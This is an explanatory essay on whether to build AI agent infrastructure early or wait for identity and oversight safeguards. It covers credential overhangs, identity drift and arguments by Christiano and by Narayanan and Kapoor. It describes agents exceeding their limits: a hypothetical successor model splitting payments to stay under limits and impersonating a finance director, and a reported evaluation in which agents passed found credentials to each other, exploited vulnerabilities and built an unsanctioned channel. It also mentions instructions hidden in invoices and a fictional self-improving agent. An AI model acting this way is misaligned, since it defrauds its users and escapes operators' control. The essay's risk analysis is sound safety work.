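# Building infrastructure for AI agents early or waiting for safeguards

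## What is agent infrastructure, and why is the timing of its construction disputed?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through software, with little human direction of each step. For example, a system that compares hotels, reserves a room, pays for it and files the receipt is an agent, but a chatbot that only suggests hotels is not. To make the booking, the agent needs things outside the AI model, such as a connection to the hotel's booking system, a way to pay and proof of whose money it is spending. Agent infrastructure means the technical systems and shared protocols outside the agent that shape how it acts on the world and deals with others.

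Companies have been building agent infrastructure quickly since late 2024, and people who think about AI safety disagree about whether they should. Some want the systems in place while agents are still weak, so that people discover problems while the faults do little harm and society has time to adjust. Others fear that more capable agents will take over the finished systems before anyone can reliably control those agents.

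Both definitions follow those in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) by Chan, Wei and colleagues, who mainly contrast changing the agent with changing its surroundings. Most safety research tries to change the agent, for instance by training it to follow instructions or to refuse harmful requests. Chan and colleagues compare this to driver training, and infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which affect every driver, including the badly trained ones. They argue that agents will need both, partly because training does not yet make a model robust against deliberate manipulation, and partly because a business that deals with someone else's agent has little way of checking the developer's claims about it.

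### Three functions

Chan and colleagues sort agent infrastructure by function. One function is attribution, which means connecting an action to whoever is responsible for it. A licence plate, for example, lets a witness trace a car to a person. For agents, a service would first check the identity of a person or company, then link that identity to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when there is a legal reason, much as internet providers share customer information in criminal investigations. An agent could also carry certificates, which are checkable claims about, for example, the tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has granted it.

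Another function of agent infrastructure is to shape interactions, as traffic lights do on roads. Chan and colleagues describe "agent channels", which separate agent traffic to an online service from other traffic. If a malicious message starts spreading from agent to agent, the service can close the channel without disrupting its human customers. They also describe oversight layers, which combine a monitor that flags doubtful actions with an interface through which a person or a trusted automated system can stop them. Protocols for messages between agents also serve this function, as do mechanisms such as escrow that hold agents to their agreements.

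The remaining function is detecting and remedying harm. A "rollback" would undo an agent's action, such as a mistaken purchase, much as a bank voids a fraudulent payment. It could not undo an injury that an agent causes through a robot. The function also includes incident reporting, which collects information about failures so that others can prevent future ones.

Chan and colleagues' definition of agent infrastructure leaves out the systems an agent needs for basic operation, such as memory and cloud computing. But hosting has to count in the question of timing, because a service that keeps agents running day and night increases what they can do, just as a payment method does.

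### Enabling and protective parts

Dividing infrastructure into enabling and protective parts is more useful than the three functions for deciding what to build early and what to hold back. Enabling infrastructure lets agents do more, through things such as tool connections, payment methods, hosting and messaging between agents. Protective infrastructure lets people identify, limit, stop or undo what agents do.

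Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book and pay for a flight to Lisbon and two nights in a hotel for under €900. The agent needs roughly these components to do this.

| Component | What it does on the trip | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tool connection | Lets the agent search and reserve in the airline's and hotel's systems | Enabling |
| Hosting | Keeps the agent running overnight while it watches fares | Enabling |
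| Agent-to-agent messaging | Lets it arrange a late check-in with the hotel's own agent | Enabling |
| Payment method | Lets it spend the traveller's money | Enabling |
| Approval step | Holds any payment above a set sum until the traveller agrees | Protective |
| Log | Records what the agent did and on whose instruction | Protective |
| Revocation | Lets the traveller or the bank cancel the agent's authority | Protective |
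| Rollback | Reverses a mistaken booking | Protective |
| Agent identity | Shows the airline whose agent is calling | Both |
| Limited credential | Opens the traveller's account, but only for bookings and only for an hour | Both |

Identity is the hardest to classify because it is both a safeguard and a way to let agents do more. Chan and colleagues value it because someone can then be held accountable if an agent misbehaves. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists identity and authorisation among the four areas where existing infrastructure keeps agents out of digital markets, alongside service discovery, interfaces and payments. For example, an airline may refuse an agent's booking if it can't tell who is responsible for it.

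The credential is a different sort of mixed case. The traveller could hand over a password instead, and the agent would book the same flight. The credential's limits make it protective, so the form of a component can matter as much as its presence.

Even the plainly protective parts of agent infrastructure tend to expand what people use agents for, so building them early is not quite the same as keeping agent use where it is. Chan and colleagues point out that an oversight layer can make an agent more useful by asking a person for help when the agent gets stuck, and that two parties might let their agents trade only because the trades can be rolled back.

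### Two stocks with one name

Much of the argument about timing uses the word "overhang", which means a stock of something usable that builds up unused and takes effect all at once when a missing part arrives. For example, a town might issue driving licences for ten years while nobody there can buy a car. The roads stay quiet and the policy looks harmless. If five thousand cars then arrive on the same day, five thousand people can start driving at once in a town that has no traffic lights because it never needed them.

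People who want to wait worry about an overhang something like the licences. It consists of unused access, meaning permissions and connections that weak agents cannot exploit but stronger ones can. *Back to the Future*, a post that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in August 2026, describes practices that would build up this kind of access in ordinary workplaces. Employees give agents their own passwords. Developers give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that open a service to anyone who presents them, because this is often the fastest way to get a trial running. Copies of the keys then sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A key like this is a standing permission, which stays valid until someone withdraws it, whichever model is using it. If the company later installs a stronger successor, a more capable model that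 replaces the earlier one in the same systems with the same permissions, the key works for that model too.

People who want to build early worry that models' abilities will get ahead of the infrastructure for using them. The result would be an overhang of abilities that models already have but that nobody has yet put to use or learned to manage. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino illustrate how this could happen with an imaginary entrepreneur who turns a sales dashboard into an online business. He registers a web address, types a code from his phone to prove who he is, clicks through menus to set up servers, and enters a credit card number. Every step assumes a human user. An agent that could write all the software for the business might still get stuck at the phone code, and nobody would see its ability to run the rest until somebody removed that obstacle. The two authors, who write from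 the company Fewsats, are concerned with lost economic value and call early work on such obstacles "crucial". The related safety argument is that people don't learn to manage an ability they haven't seen in use.

When people build infrastructure ahead of what agents can do, unused access builds up in accounts, keys and connections. If they hold infrastructure back while developers keep improving models, the models' unused capability grows instead. Reducing one kind of overhang can increase the other, so the advice to "avoid an overhang" is too vague to follow unless the person giving it says which kind they mean and why it is more dangerous.

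### The two positions

The main argument for building early is that nobody can list in advance all the ways agents will fail once they book, pay and negotiate among strangers, and some of those failures will appear only in real use. While agents are weak, a failure is more likely to result in a wrong ticket or a leaked file than in irreparable harm, and engineers can learn from each one what to fix. Banks, courts, insurers and ordinary users also need time to adapt, which is hard to do with something that does not exist yet. Some opportunities may also expire. Chan and colleagues note that agents have had trouble with websites made for people, which gives their users a reason to accept separate agent channels. That reason weakens once agents can handle the human websites, so they think that encouraging the channels could be "time-sensitive".

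One argument for waiting is that infrastructure built now would give a stronger future agent a ready-made means of action. A capable model with no accounts, money or access to other machines has few ways to do damage, whatever it is inclined to do. Each connection that people build removes an obstacle that such a model would otherwise have to overcome by itself, perhaps slowly and perhaps visibly. Waiting also avoids a commitment that might be hard to reverse. Chan and colleagues warn that once a flawed protocol is in common use, anyone who leaves it loses contact with everyone who stays.

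The case for building early holds only if lessons from weak agents carry over to strong ones and society acts on those lessons in time. The case for waiting holds only if limited access is what really holds a stronger agent back and somebody produces the missing safeguards during the wait. One can accept parts of both. Chan and colleagues take no stance on priorities, though they suggest that infrastructure for more distant capabilities could be delayed, and they give the enforcement of complex agreements as an example of something that depends on advanced agents. Government advice also falls between the two positions. On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and international partners recommended that organisations begin with controlled deployments and limit agents' access to sensitive resources, according to *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity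 Governance*, an article by Apostolu, a marketing manager at the identity company Okta.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Much of the enabling infrastructure already exists. The most widely used piece is probably the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Without MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, the model suggests opening the calendar, creating a ticket and sending an email, and the user has to carry out each step. The AI company Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, and the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025.

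Developers downloaded MCP's software kits more than 90 million times in November 2025. Monthly downloads were close to half a billion by 28 July 2026 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*) and passed 700 million in the 30 days to 23 November (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). One project can download the same kit many times, so these numbers are a better guide to the trend than to how many agents are in use. MCP connections now extend well beyond office software to video and 3D design programs, and one open-source project lets users direct machines from robot dogs to industrial equipment without changing the robots' own code.

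Agents can also exchange messages and work together across company boundaries. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that the main protocol for this, Agent-to-Agent (A2A), reached version 1.0 in April 2026 and has the support of over 150 organisations. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell platforms for running agents.

Payment is at an earlier stage. Dey and Viradecha examined Fetch.ai's Agentverse, a platform whose registry listed more than 36,000 agents in early 2026. Its payment protocol lets agents charge for services and pay each other, in ordinary currency or in digital tokens. The platform is unfinished. Of about 204 functions in its documentation, 29 worked fully with the standard access credential and another 15 needed special authentication or parameters. Dey and Viradecha describe the built-in governance controls on current agent platforms, Agentverse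 included, as minimal. Legal protection is also improvised, since it relies on credit card rules that lawmakers wrote for human shoppers. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports a remark by the payments lawyer Judie Rinearson, at a 2026 industry conference on authentication, that the law protects people against fraudulent purchases by agents through these rules.

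The protective parts of agent infrastructure lag behind the rest, most clearly in identity. MCP gained its authorisation system in March 2025, four months after its launch. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, August 2026) says this system still assumes "a person approving access in a browser". But more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud while the user is absent, or that pass part of their authority to other agents. The maintainers plan to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens with a standard way for services to recognise such agents.

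According to NIST, established standards already let an organisation issue narrow, short-lived credentials, and the problem is largely that people in a hurry do not use them. The gap is wider for consumers, because a shop has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and the industry body FIDO is still in the early phases of work on credentials that would tie an agent to its user. An agent from one platform also cannot yet reliably prove its identity and reputation on another, a problem that Dey and Viradecha call unresolved. NIST began its project on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity programme, said that standards are normally "in a much more mature place" when such work begins. NIST published ten design tenets in October, and Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*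 says NIST admits that current standards and technology do not fully meet them.

Even the successful protocols are still changing. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped a basic feature of the original design, a change that TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* called breaking for existing systems.

At the end of 2026, tool connections and agent messaging are already in wide use, so the choice is narrower than whether to build or wait. It is now about how much more to add, how quickly, and how many permissions to leave in place while identity standards are still being developed.

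### Weak compared with what?

Both positions rely on the word "weak", which has no fixed meaning. In 2025 Chan and colleagues opened their paper with the example of OpenAI's Operator, which could compare products and buy goods online through a web browser, and they noted how much agents struggled with pages made for people. By August 2026 NIST was concerned that an agent with its user's password may be hard to tell from the user, and that even an agent with strictly limited authority may widen its own access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential. An agent that counted as strong in early 2025 counts as weak in late 2026, and the same will presumably happen to today's leading agents.

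"Build while agents are weak" is odd advice because it has no end date. Each year's agents are weak compared with the next year's, so the advice always applies, and so does the warning about stronger successors. The handover from weak agents to stronger ones is already partly under way. MCP was released in November 2024, and any key or connection that a developer set up in its first months is available to whatever model now runs in that system, unless someone has since revoked it.

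It may be more useful to compare an agent with whatever has to catch its mistakes. If a bank can spot an agent's bad payment and reverse it the same day, the agent is weak in the sense that early builders need, however well it scores on tests. An agent that can pass for its own user is no longer weak in that sense, even if next year's model will outperform it at everything.

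## How could infrastructure built for weak agents make stronger ones more dangerous?

Suppose a building-supplies company gives an agent access to its email and accounting system to match suppliers' invoices to orders. The agent misreads dates and mishandles unusual attachments, and the staff spend an hour or two each week correcting its mistakes, but nothing worse happens. After a few months they tire of approving every small payment, so they let the agent pay invoices under €500 by itself, then under €5,000. Later they let it update suppliers' bank details too. The two clerks who used to do this work move to other jobs.

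Then the software vendor replaces the model behind the product with a stronger one. The company does nothing, and the key to the accounting system and the €5,000 limit stay the same. But the new model can do things with them that the old one could not, such as splitting a large payment into several small ones or answering the bank's questions in the style of the finance director.

After a year of harmless errors, the staff understandably concluded that the access was safe, but they only had evidence that it was safe with that particular model. By the time the model changed, they had widened the access several times and come to rely on it, so withdrawing it would disrupt their work.

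The story doesn't include a reason why the new model would misuse its access. It might follow instructions that a fraudster hid in an invoice, or it might pursue its task in a way nobody intended. People who worry about building infrastructure early assume that one or the other will happen somewhere, and they are concerned about how much the agent could do when it does.

*LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that language models look useful and largely harmless as tools, but that anyone who improves these tools also improves them for later AI systems that pursue their own goals. As an alternative to waiting, the post considers speeding up work on agents so that influential ones arrive before the stock of ready-made tools gets too large. *Agentic mess* is a fictional story in which open-source developers refine agent templates and a shared network of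 agents, and a small group then releases a self-improving agent into that network. The story illustrates how the danger could arise, but it is not evidence that this is likely.

### Ten steps in a row

A better model can make an agent much more dangerous without any new permissions. Suppose an unwanted plan at the company has ten steps that must all succeed. The agent finds a supplier that no longer trades, changes the supplier's bank details, produces a matching order and invoice, and so on until the money has left the account. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes all ten about 11% of the time (0.8^10). At 98% a step, it completes them about 82% of the time.

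| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all ten steps | Average failed attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 8.3 |
| 90% | 35% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.7 |
| 98% | 82% | 0.2 |

The number of failed attempts may matter as much as the success rate. With an 80% success rate per step, the agent fails about eight times for every success, and each failure gives somebody a chance to notice something odd. At 98%, it usually succeeds on the first try. The weak agent's failures also tend to come early. Almost half of its attempts fail by the end of the third step, and only 13% reach the tenth. Staff who investigate these failures will mostly find a strange search or a rejected form, which looks like one of the agent's usual mistakes.

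The calculation assumes that all the steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that the agent gets a single try at each. The philosopher Toby Ord's model of agents similarly assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning the risk of failure is the same at every moment of a task. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, a forum post that discusses this model, estimates that on current trends agents will not complete month-long plans half the time until about January 2029, which would give safety researchers some time. But the post warns that this margin would collapse if agents learned to stay coherent over long tasks as people do.

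Retries make even a weak agent more dangerous. If an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time can retry each failed step once without anyone noticing, its success rate per step rises to 96%, and a ten-step plan succeeds about 66% of the time with the same model. Infrastructure can supply the retries. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an operating system, using a setup that could kill and restart agents that got stuck. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and three co-authors criticised Google's evidence, but still thought it added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

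### What the argument needs

For inherited access to be a serious danger in practice, four things have to be true:

- A stronger successor fits the connections that people made for the earlier model.
- Permissions stay valid until someone withdraws them.
- Models improve faster than people review the permissions.
- The infrastructure gives the successor reach that it would otherwise lack.

A stronger model can usually use the connections built for a weaker one. With MCP and similar protocols, a developer can change the model behind an application without changing the tools it connects to. Vendors can also switch the model for everyone at once. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, gives an example from ChatGPT. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1% of users used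 one on any given day. GPT-5 then came with a switcher that chooses the model automatically, and use of thinking models rose dramatically. Many people got a different model without asking for one. Old permissions matter little in a chatbot, but a vendor could replace the model behind an invoice agent in the same way. Sometimes a protocol change breaks old connections, which at least gives engineers a reason to review them.

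Standing permissions are common, although companies have alternatives. *AI security when authorization outlives intent*, an article from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, cites a figure from the security organisation OWASP that credentials stay active for an average of 47 days after they are no longer needed. It describes an agent that finishes its task on day 10 for an employee who leaves on day 30, while the agent's token remains valid for 90 days. A better system would revoke the token on day 10. Organisations seem to want this, since a Cloud Security Alliance report lists short-lived, task-specific access among the capabilities they ask for most.

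The 47-day average doesn't cover the building-supplies company's situation, though. Its agent uses the accounting key every day, so a search for unneeded credentials would miss it. The company would have to check whether the key is still appropriate for the model that now has it.

The Kantara Initiative, a non-profit that works on digital identity, lists this problem among the risks from AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, it uses the term "identity drift" for when an agent's capabilities evolve while its trust and authorisation levels stay the same. The group had planned to extend its framework for human identities to agents but found the two too different. One difference, according to the Kantara Initiative's *The Digital Identity Risk Universe* (2026), is that someone can change an agent's underlying model, memory,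 tools or access rights, which may affect its identity or how far others should trust it. A company that replaces a clerk normally closes the old account and opens a new one, but it can replace an agent's model without changing the account.

Kantara's finding is expert judgement, not measurement. A group of identity specialists compiled the list in early 2026, chose not to score the risks, and marked the document as an initial draft. So specialists recognise identity drift as a problem, but their list doesn't show how often it happens or how much harm it does.

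Some safeguards could even make identity drift harder to see. The paper *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework, published in February 2026, under which an agent earns more autonomy by demonstrating that it is trustworthy. This makes sense while the model stays the same. But if an agent spends a year earning autonomy and the vendor then replaces the model, the new model inherits its predecessor's good record unless someone resets it.

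The evidence on how well companies review permissions comes mostly from surveys, and it isn't encouraging. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and authorization the operating system for AI security* cites a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business leaders in which only 21% had a mature governance model for autonomous agents. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports on a survey, commissioned by the security vendor Aembit, in which more than two-thirds of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's. Aembit has an interest in the result, but it's hard to see how a company could review an agent's permissions without knowing which actions were the agent's. Asking a person to approve every action doesn't solve this. The Cloud Security Alliance article describes an agent from the software company Replit that deleted 1,206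 records in seconds, and attributes the problem to "consent fatigue", since nobody can properly review 5,000 operations a minute.

Whether infrastructure adds reach is the hardest of the four conditions to judge, but a theft in August 2025 suggests that it can add a great deal. Attackers stole credentials from Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that customers can connect to their own systems, and used them to reach more than 700 organisations in ten days, according to *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a guide from the security vendor Adversa AI. Some of the credentials had stayed active for months after the business reason for them had ended. Outsiders carried out this theft, but an agent with the same credentials would have had the same reach.

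The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 is more ambiguous. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the agents found working Hugging Face credentials and passed them to each other, as Biometric Update reports from an investigation by the AI evaluation organisation METR. People who want to wait are concerned about this kind of unused access. But the agents also exploited vulnerabilities, and about 1,200 of them set up their own communication channel, although their operators had meant them to work in isolation. A sufficiently capable agent may benefit less from ready-made infrastructure than a mediocre one, because it can build some of what it lacks.

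### The speed-limits reply

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the most developed reasons to doubt that stronger agents will suddenly take over ready-made systems. It compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. In their account, AI goes through four stages before it changes much in the world: researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, people adopt the products, and then organisations, laws and habits change around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in models doesn't produce an equally sudden change in society.

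Self-driving cars illustrate the limit on products. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar loop of driving, collecting data and improving, but it took more than two decades because safety restricted how much each round of testing could expand on the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a gap between capability and reliability also holds back agents. Even a mistake in booking travel costs enough that companies can't simply let an agent learn from its errors with real customers.

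Adoption is slow for a different reason. People need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Organisations take even longer. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners had rearranged buildings, jobs and training around it, almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

The limits are strictest where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 cases where software was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk prediction. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The essay also describes a tool from the company Epic for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of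 its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the condition. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious about new tools.

The reply, applied to agents, is that nobody gives an untested system access to anything important. A system must first perform reliably in less critical settings, and one that misbehaves there goes no further. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owner shuts it down long before anyone considers letting it run a factory. On this view, few organisations will have given agents broad powers by the time a much stronger model arrives, and there will be no economy full of ready-made systems for it to take over.

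The essay also relies on controls outside the model, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, stopping it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold, and making its actions reversible. In the ten-step example, if one step is a payment check that stops nine out of ten unwanted payments, the plan's chance of success falls from 82% to about 8%, even with 98% reliability on the other nine steps. This assumes the check works as well against a strong agent as against a weak one, which is easier to ensure for a fixed spending limit than for a tired employee reading explanations.

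*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restates Narayanan and Kapoor's basic view from 2025 that the pace of human and organisational change will limit society's transformation more than progress in capabilities will. This is a good reason to doubt that a new model could take over most of the economy at once, but it is less reassuring for a company that has already adopted an agent and widened its permissions.

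### How the speed limits could fail here

The limits on adoption apply most clearly to a company's first agent. Its replacement may not face them, because the company has already rearranged the work, moved the clerks and issued the permissions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* accepts that with today's AI tools "deployment of new capabilities is instantaneous", but argues that deployment is not diffusion, which depends on how much people use a capability and for what. At the building-supplies company, however, the agent already pays invoices all day, so a new model would be in use as soon as it was deployed.

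This would matter beyond scattered companies only if many organisations gave agents consequential work before the stronger model appeared. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but that the adoption rate should be monitored. If it rises sharply, the reply becomes much weaker.

The reply also depends on companies testing each new model as a new system. A company could put each successor through the same low-stakes trial as the first agent and reduce its permissions until it passes. If companies instead apply the old model's record to its successor, only the model that was replaced will have gone through the gradual testing that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

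Dependence on a few suppliers could also weaken the limits. Thousands of companies may have adopted agents slowly and separately, but if one vendor provides the model for all those agents, that vendor can replace them all in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for a similar case, in which a misbehaving agent that controls almost every consumer device might cause a catastrophic loss of data. They regard such concentration of power as a bigger problem than the accident itself.

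Harm may not require any adoption. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan explained that their speed-limits argument was about labour markets, and that an attacker doesn't need to go through slow organisational change to do damage. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan spoke more broadly of bottlenecks before AI's impacts, "both good and bad", though he added that they applied especially to integrating AI into the economy. The narrower statement from May seems right for inherited access, because an agent with an unwanted plan can use permissions that the company granted for something else, without persuading anyone to adopt anything.

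For misuse, Kapoor and Narayanan rely instead on resilience, meaning defences across society that limit harm when something goes wrong. They expect many of the same defences to help against agents that act against their users' intentions. But in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues called resilience the most neglected component of the response to AI. If they are right, the reply currently depends on defences that are largely missing.

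*Lab vs. Life*, a response to the essay, contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed field trials at every stage, with AlphaZero, which needed none. If developers can train agents for office work in simulated offices, reliability per step could jump from 80% to 98% between one release and the next, with no slow period of real use in which people might notice the change. Narayanan (2026) allows for something like this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.

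Even so, much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports caution about access. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and they want to prevent capable systems from gaining too much power. They write in their guide that many of the limits on AI systems' power "are (and should be) external to those systems". *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) likewise argues that an AI system's impact depends greatly on how people design its environment. Permissions, payment methods and tool connections are a large part of an agent's environment, so someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about speed limits has reason to be careful about which of those limits the new infrastructure removes.

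### Agents that can use ordinary websites

Another reply is that strong agents may not need special infrastructure. Operator, the shopping agent that Chan and colleagues describe, already worked through an ordinary web browser. If an agent can use any website as a person does, it gains little from a tool connection built for weaker agents. Building early then looks less dangerous than feared, but waiting also looks less useful, since withholding the connection would hardly restrict the agent.

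Skill can replace a special connection to a service more easily than it can replace the authority to act there. An agent that can fill in every form on a bank's website still can't move a customer's money unless it is given the customer's login, steals it, or finds a way around it. As agents get better at browsing, a special payment interface matters less, but a saved password becomes more dangerous because a more capable agent can do more with the account.

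## Does waiting create an overhang of its own?

The building-supplies company could have avoided the problem of inherited access by not connecting an agent to its accounts. But the developer would have gone on improving the model. If the company gave in after three years, perhaps because its competitors had all automated their invoices, its first agent would be very capable, and nobody there would have practice supervising agents.

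People who want to build early worry that many organisations will end up in this position at once. Nobody has measured how likely that is. Researchers have argued about similar overhangs, first over neglected work on agents and then over computer chips that pile up during a pause in AI development.

### Dry tinder

In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organisation incubated the evaluation group now called METR, argued that neglecting agents could be risky. AI companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger language models. An agent was mostly an ordinary program around such a model, which split a task into steps and had the model carry out each one. Christiano reasoned that if agents mattered a lot for performance but attracted only millions, small investments would bring large improvements, and investors would eventually notice. He called this "dry tinder", because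 once the money arrived, researchers would make all the easy improvements in quick succession.

On this view, anyone who makes an easy improvement today leaves one fewer for the later rush, so AI progresses slightly faster now and slightly slower later. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now, through better agents, would slow it by half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a later day is worth about twice as much as a present one, because safety researchers will have more powerful systems to study by then and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

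Let c be the number of days regained later for each day lost now, and let v be the value of a later day relative to a present one. The net effect of each day lost now, in present days, is c × v − 1.

| Days returned later (c) | Net effect if v = 2 | Net effect if v = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

With Christiano's central guesses (c = 0.5 and v = 2), the gain and the loss cancel exactly, so a small change in either guess determines whether acceleration helps or hurts. Neither guess is based on a measurement.

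Christiano, also ambivalent, leaned slightly towards thinking that better agents would be good overall, but he was hesitant about speeding them up on purpose and strongly discouraged anyone from doing so for the sake of safety. Companies were already looking for the same improvements, so a safety researcher would add little. He instead defended publishing information about what agents can and cannot do. Publishing test results may attract some investment, but he guessed that the benefits were five to ten times as large as the downsides. It also lets people learn about an unused capability without using it.

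The value of c depends on how neglected the work is. If every kind of AI progress sped up by a day, powerful AI would arrive one day sooner and none of that time would be regained later, so Christiano reasoned that c must average zero across all kinds of progress. It is above zero in areas with little investment, which can expand quickly later, and below zero in areas that already have heavy investment. He guessed 0.5 for agents in 2023, when few people were paying for work on them. Agents are no longer neglected, as the growth of MCP and commercial agent platforms shows. For tool connections at least, c is presumably much closer to zero now, which by Christiano's own arithmetic counts against further acceleration.

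Some weak evidence also suggests that c was never very high. When Christiano made a similar argument elsewhere in 2023, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technological progress, replied that his colleagues had looked at past advances in AI and other technologies. They found that a large advance didn't seem to affect the rate of progress afterwards, whereas Christiano's argument implies that progress should slow down. The work was unpublished, the dataset was small and nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. The researcher still thought Christiano was probably right.

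### From agent design to infrastructure

Christiano was writing about the design of agents, not the systems around them, but his argument applies fairly well to infrastructure in one respect. Like a better agent design, a new tool connection or payment method can make an existing model much more useful at a tiny fraction of the cost of training a new one. If nobody builds it while models improve, the reward for building it grows.

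The value of waiting depends heavily on how quickly people could build the infrastructure later. In the same 2023 discussion, Christiano said that delay is least useful for improvements that are obvious and have short lead times, since somebody will make them as soon as they are worth having. For example, a developer might connect an agent to a calendar in an afternoon. If nobody does so this year, somebody will in the first week that agents are good enough to need it, and the delay will have achieved almost nothing. Refund rules for purchases by agents are different because banks, card networks and shops have to agree on them, which could take years however much money is available. Delaying the rules might therefore delay the day when agents spend freely. But the rules are also a safeguard, so a late start could leave people without them when agents begin to spend anyway.

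The formula also has no term for unused access. A new connection may come with a key that stays valid for years, whereas a better way of splitting a task into steps leaves no account open. In Christiano's central guess, the benefits and harms of early building are equal, so a small added harm from leftover permissions, or a small drop in c, would make it harmful on balance. The formula also leaves out possible benefits, such as what people learn from using weak agents, which the formal models in the next section include.

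One commenter on Christiano's post distinguished work that others would soon do anyway from work that they would not. The same distinction applies to infrastructure. If a cautious company declines to build a payment method for agents and a competitor launches one a month later, the delay creates almost no overhang, but it also achieves little. An overhang can build up only if enough companies hold back that the infrastructure doesn't get built.

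### Agents made of readable steps

Christiano's slightly positive view of agents also assumed that a person could read each step an agent takes and judge whether it is sensible. He had in mind systems like AutoGPT, a 2023 program that gives a language model a goal and has it choose one step after another. If such agents work well, companies can reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive their developers. He therefore thought people would be safer the more they relied on such agents instead of larger models.

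A commenter disputed this and expected developers to train agents end to end with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a whole task many times and training strengthens whatever leads to a good result. Such an agent wouldn't have to work in steps that a person would choose or understand. The commenter considered end-to-end training one of the worst ways to develop AI if people want it to be easy to align, meaning easy to get to act as they intend, and also said that AutoGPT didn't work. Christiano guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance. He revised his post to clarify that he meant agents made of readable parts.

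The commenter's forecast about training has held up better. As of 2026, reinforcement learning on long tasks is a standard part of training leading agents. For instance, an agent might try to repair software in a simulated office and receive a reward if the software then passes its tests. Christiano was right that models would gain more and more from writing out their reasoning and using tools, and today's agents do both. But rewarding the final result doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning shows how the agent reached it, so readable text is weaker evidence of safety than he hoped.

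This removes much of the reason to think that agents are a particularly safe form of AI, and with it much of what tipped Christiano towards a positive view. Infrastructure can restore a little of what was lost. When an agent books a flight through a tool connection, the airline can record a request with a date, a price and a passenger's name, regardless of what went on inside the model. This record shows what the agent did but not why, and it is harder to get when the agent clicks around a website as a person would.

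### Do models have abilities that nobody uses?

Christiano assumed an overhang. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions between people and agents, provides the best evidence that one exists in agents. The researchers could follow a piece of work from start to finish in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also used data from the interface through which outside companies use Anthropic's models, where they could see a much wider range of uses but only one action at a time.

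The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, had a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

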